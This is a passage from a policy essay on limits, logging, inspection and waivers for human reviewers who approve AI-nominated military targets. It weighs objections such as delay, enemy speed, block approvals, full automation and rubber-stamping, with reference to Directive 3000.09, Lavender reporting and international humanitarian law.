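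**Logs** would have to record when a reviewer opened and closed each file, which sources they looked at, what they decided, and how long they had worked since their last break. Software could then flag a breach of the limits the same day. American cytology laboratories checked by hand and rarely noticed breaches. The log should include sources because a reviewer could leave a file open while doing something else. Managers could use the log to rank reviewers by speed, and a rule against that would be sensible, since the log is supposed to discourage rushing.

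Times alone can't show whether the evidence justified an approval, so an inspector would have to re-read some of the files. Suppose one approval in 20 lacked adequate evidence. A random sample of 59 files would then have about a 95% chance of including at least one such approval (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). At ten minutes a file, one person could re-read the sample in about ten hours. The inspector should come from outside the cell's chain of command and should see the evidence as it stood at the time, because later information could make a reasonable decision look careless.

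A partial model already exists for **waivers**. Under last year's defence act, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason, the system and the expected duration, and it must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex. An earlier act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, and suggest closing that gap.

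Those notices cover the approval of weapons, so a waiver of review time in a cell would need its own rule. A 30-day deadline would also be too slow. At the average rate of the Iran campaign, American forces would have struck about 10,000 targets before a notice about a first-day waiver was due. A cell could instead report each waiver to an inspector within 24 hours, as British air traffic providers do when they relax a limit. It could also send Congress a monthly summary with the number of nominations approved under waivers and the median review time, without identifying any target.

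Reports of near misses would help too, because the errors a cell catches in time are some of the best information it will get. Both committees' bills include a system for reporting AI incidents, and the Senate version explicitly covers near misses. If a reviewer catches a clinic listed as a barracks, other cells that use the same database should hear about it.

### Delay costs lives and targets

A missile launcher may fire on a city and drive away while a reviewer is still reading, so delays can also kill civilians.

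The objection is right for targets like this, and a commander needs the power to shorten the review. But a ten-minute minimum delays a strike by only ten minutes if a reviewer is free, and longer delays come from having too few reviewers. Most prepared targets can wait, so the launcher is a good reason for a narrow waiver but not for reviewing every target on the list that quickly.

Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight of targeting software but warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine against controls that cause missed opportunities. He expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. A cell could tie its minimum review time to measured errors. If reviewers caught as many planted errors in six minutes as in ten, the minimum could fall to six. It should rise again if a software update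 introduced new kinds of mistake.

### An enemy without limits gains an advantage

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 says that "speed wins". Basumallik and colleagues also quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo is about adopting AI across the military, but the same reasoning would count against any limit on target review. An enemy that approves targets in seconds may destroy a force that takes ten minutes to approve each one.

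The legal reply is that the duty to verify doesn't depend on the enemy's behaviour, because under Article 51(8) of the Protocol one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. An officer whose troops are under fire may not find this argument very persuasive.

The 28 reviewer-shifts a day in the worked schedule are also few compared with the staff needed to attack 1,000 targets. Wrong approvals waste weapons too. If 10% of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong place, the force uses up at least 100 weapons on those strikes without harming the enemy. The objection remains strong for artillery duels and missile defence, where a few seconds can decide who survives, but it is much weaker for a target list that the attacker spent months preparing.

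### Limits encourage block approval or full automation

If each nomination takes ten minutes to review, a commander may approve 50 at once or define the target so broadly that nobody reviews individuals. The law allows some of this. Wolf describes how forces can declare all active members of an armed group lawful targets and then only have to establish who belongs to it. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Lavender software did most of that identification.

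A cap should therefore count people and places rather than the commander's signatures. A group approval covering 50 houses would count as 50 nominations, with a lower weight where the houses really share the same evidence. Experience with cervical slides suggests that people will look for whatever counts least toward the limit, so inspectors should check whether group approvals become more common after a limit begins.

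Full automation is the more serious way around limits on reviewers. They make decision-support software more expensive to use, but an autonomous weapon doesn't need a reviewer for each target. Directive 3000.09 slows the switch to autonomous weapons by requiring senior approval, but that requirement can be waived. The House proposal would help by putting both kinds of system under one policy. The Pentagon could then require at least as much evidence before an autonomous weapon attacks a type of target as a reviewer would need to approve the attack. Unless the two standards are linked, a strict limit on human review could leave fewer people involved in decisions to kill.

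### A break does not help someone who cannot refuse

Even a well-rested reviewer may see only a name, a score and an approve button. Human Rights Watch cites an officer, quoted by +972 Magazine, who felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. Human Rights Watch argues that real judgement requires training, information, time and suitable procedures, and that people may be unable to tell whether the output of opaque software is reliable.

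This objection is correct, and no limit on hours or cases resolves it. Wolf doubts that a reviewer could retrace how the software combined many pieces of data, especially under wartime deadlines. He thinks the reviewer needs access to at least some of the underlying data to have any chance of catching a mistake. The reviewer also needs authority, so a cell could make every rejection stand unless a named commander overrules it in writing, and record how often that happens.

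Limits are still worth having once reviewers get the information, because reading it takes time. Planting errors could show whether reviewers lack time or information. If they miss as many errors in ten minutes as in one, the extra time doesn't help, and the cell should look at what is in the files and whether reviewers feel free to reject them.

### Limits make a flawed list look respectable

Guyot and Moyes worry that permissive international rules will validate a slide towards more automated violence. Limits on reviewers could have a similar effect. After a strike on a family home, a spokesperson could truthfully say that a rested officer had reviewed the nomination for the full ten minutes, even if the software had learned from biased data or commanders had accepted very weak evidence of membership in an armed group.

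Wolf's analysis helps explain why this would be a poor defence. He argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, including deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing the features the software looks for, and finding the person before the attack. Complying with a time limit covers only one of these stages. Wolf also says that using software with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids outright, if reviewers don't correct the errors.

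Careful review can also show that a target list is bad. If reviewers with enough time reject 30% of nominations, the force has strong evidence against its own software, which it would not have if they approved everything in 20 seconds. A rule could require an independent review of the software above a set rejection rate, although commanders who wanted to keep using it might then press reviewers to reject less. Someone outside the chain of command would need to receive the figures. If only the cell's commander sees them, the critics' concern is well founded, because the public would hear about the ten-minute reviews but not the 30% rejection rate.
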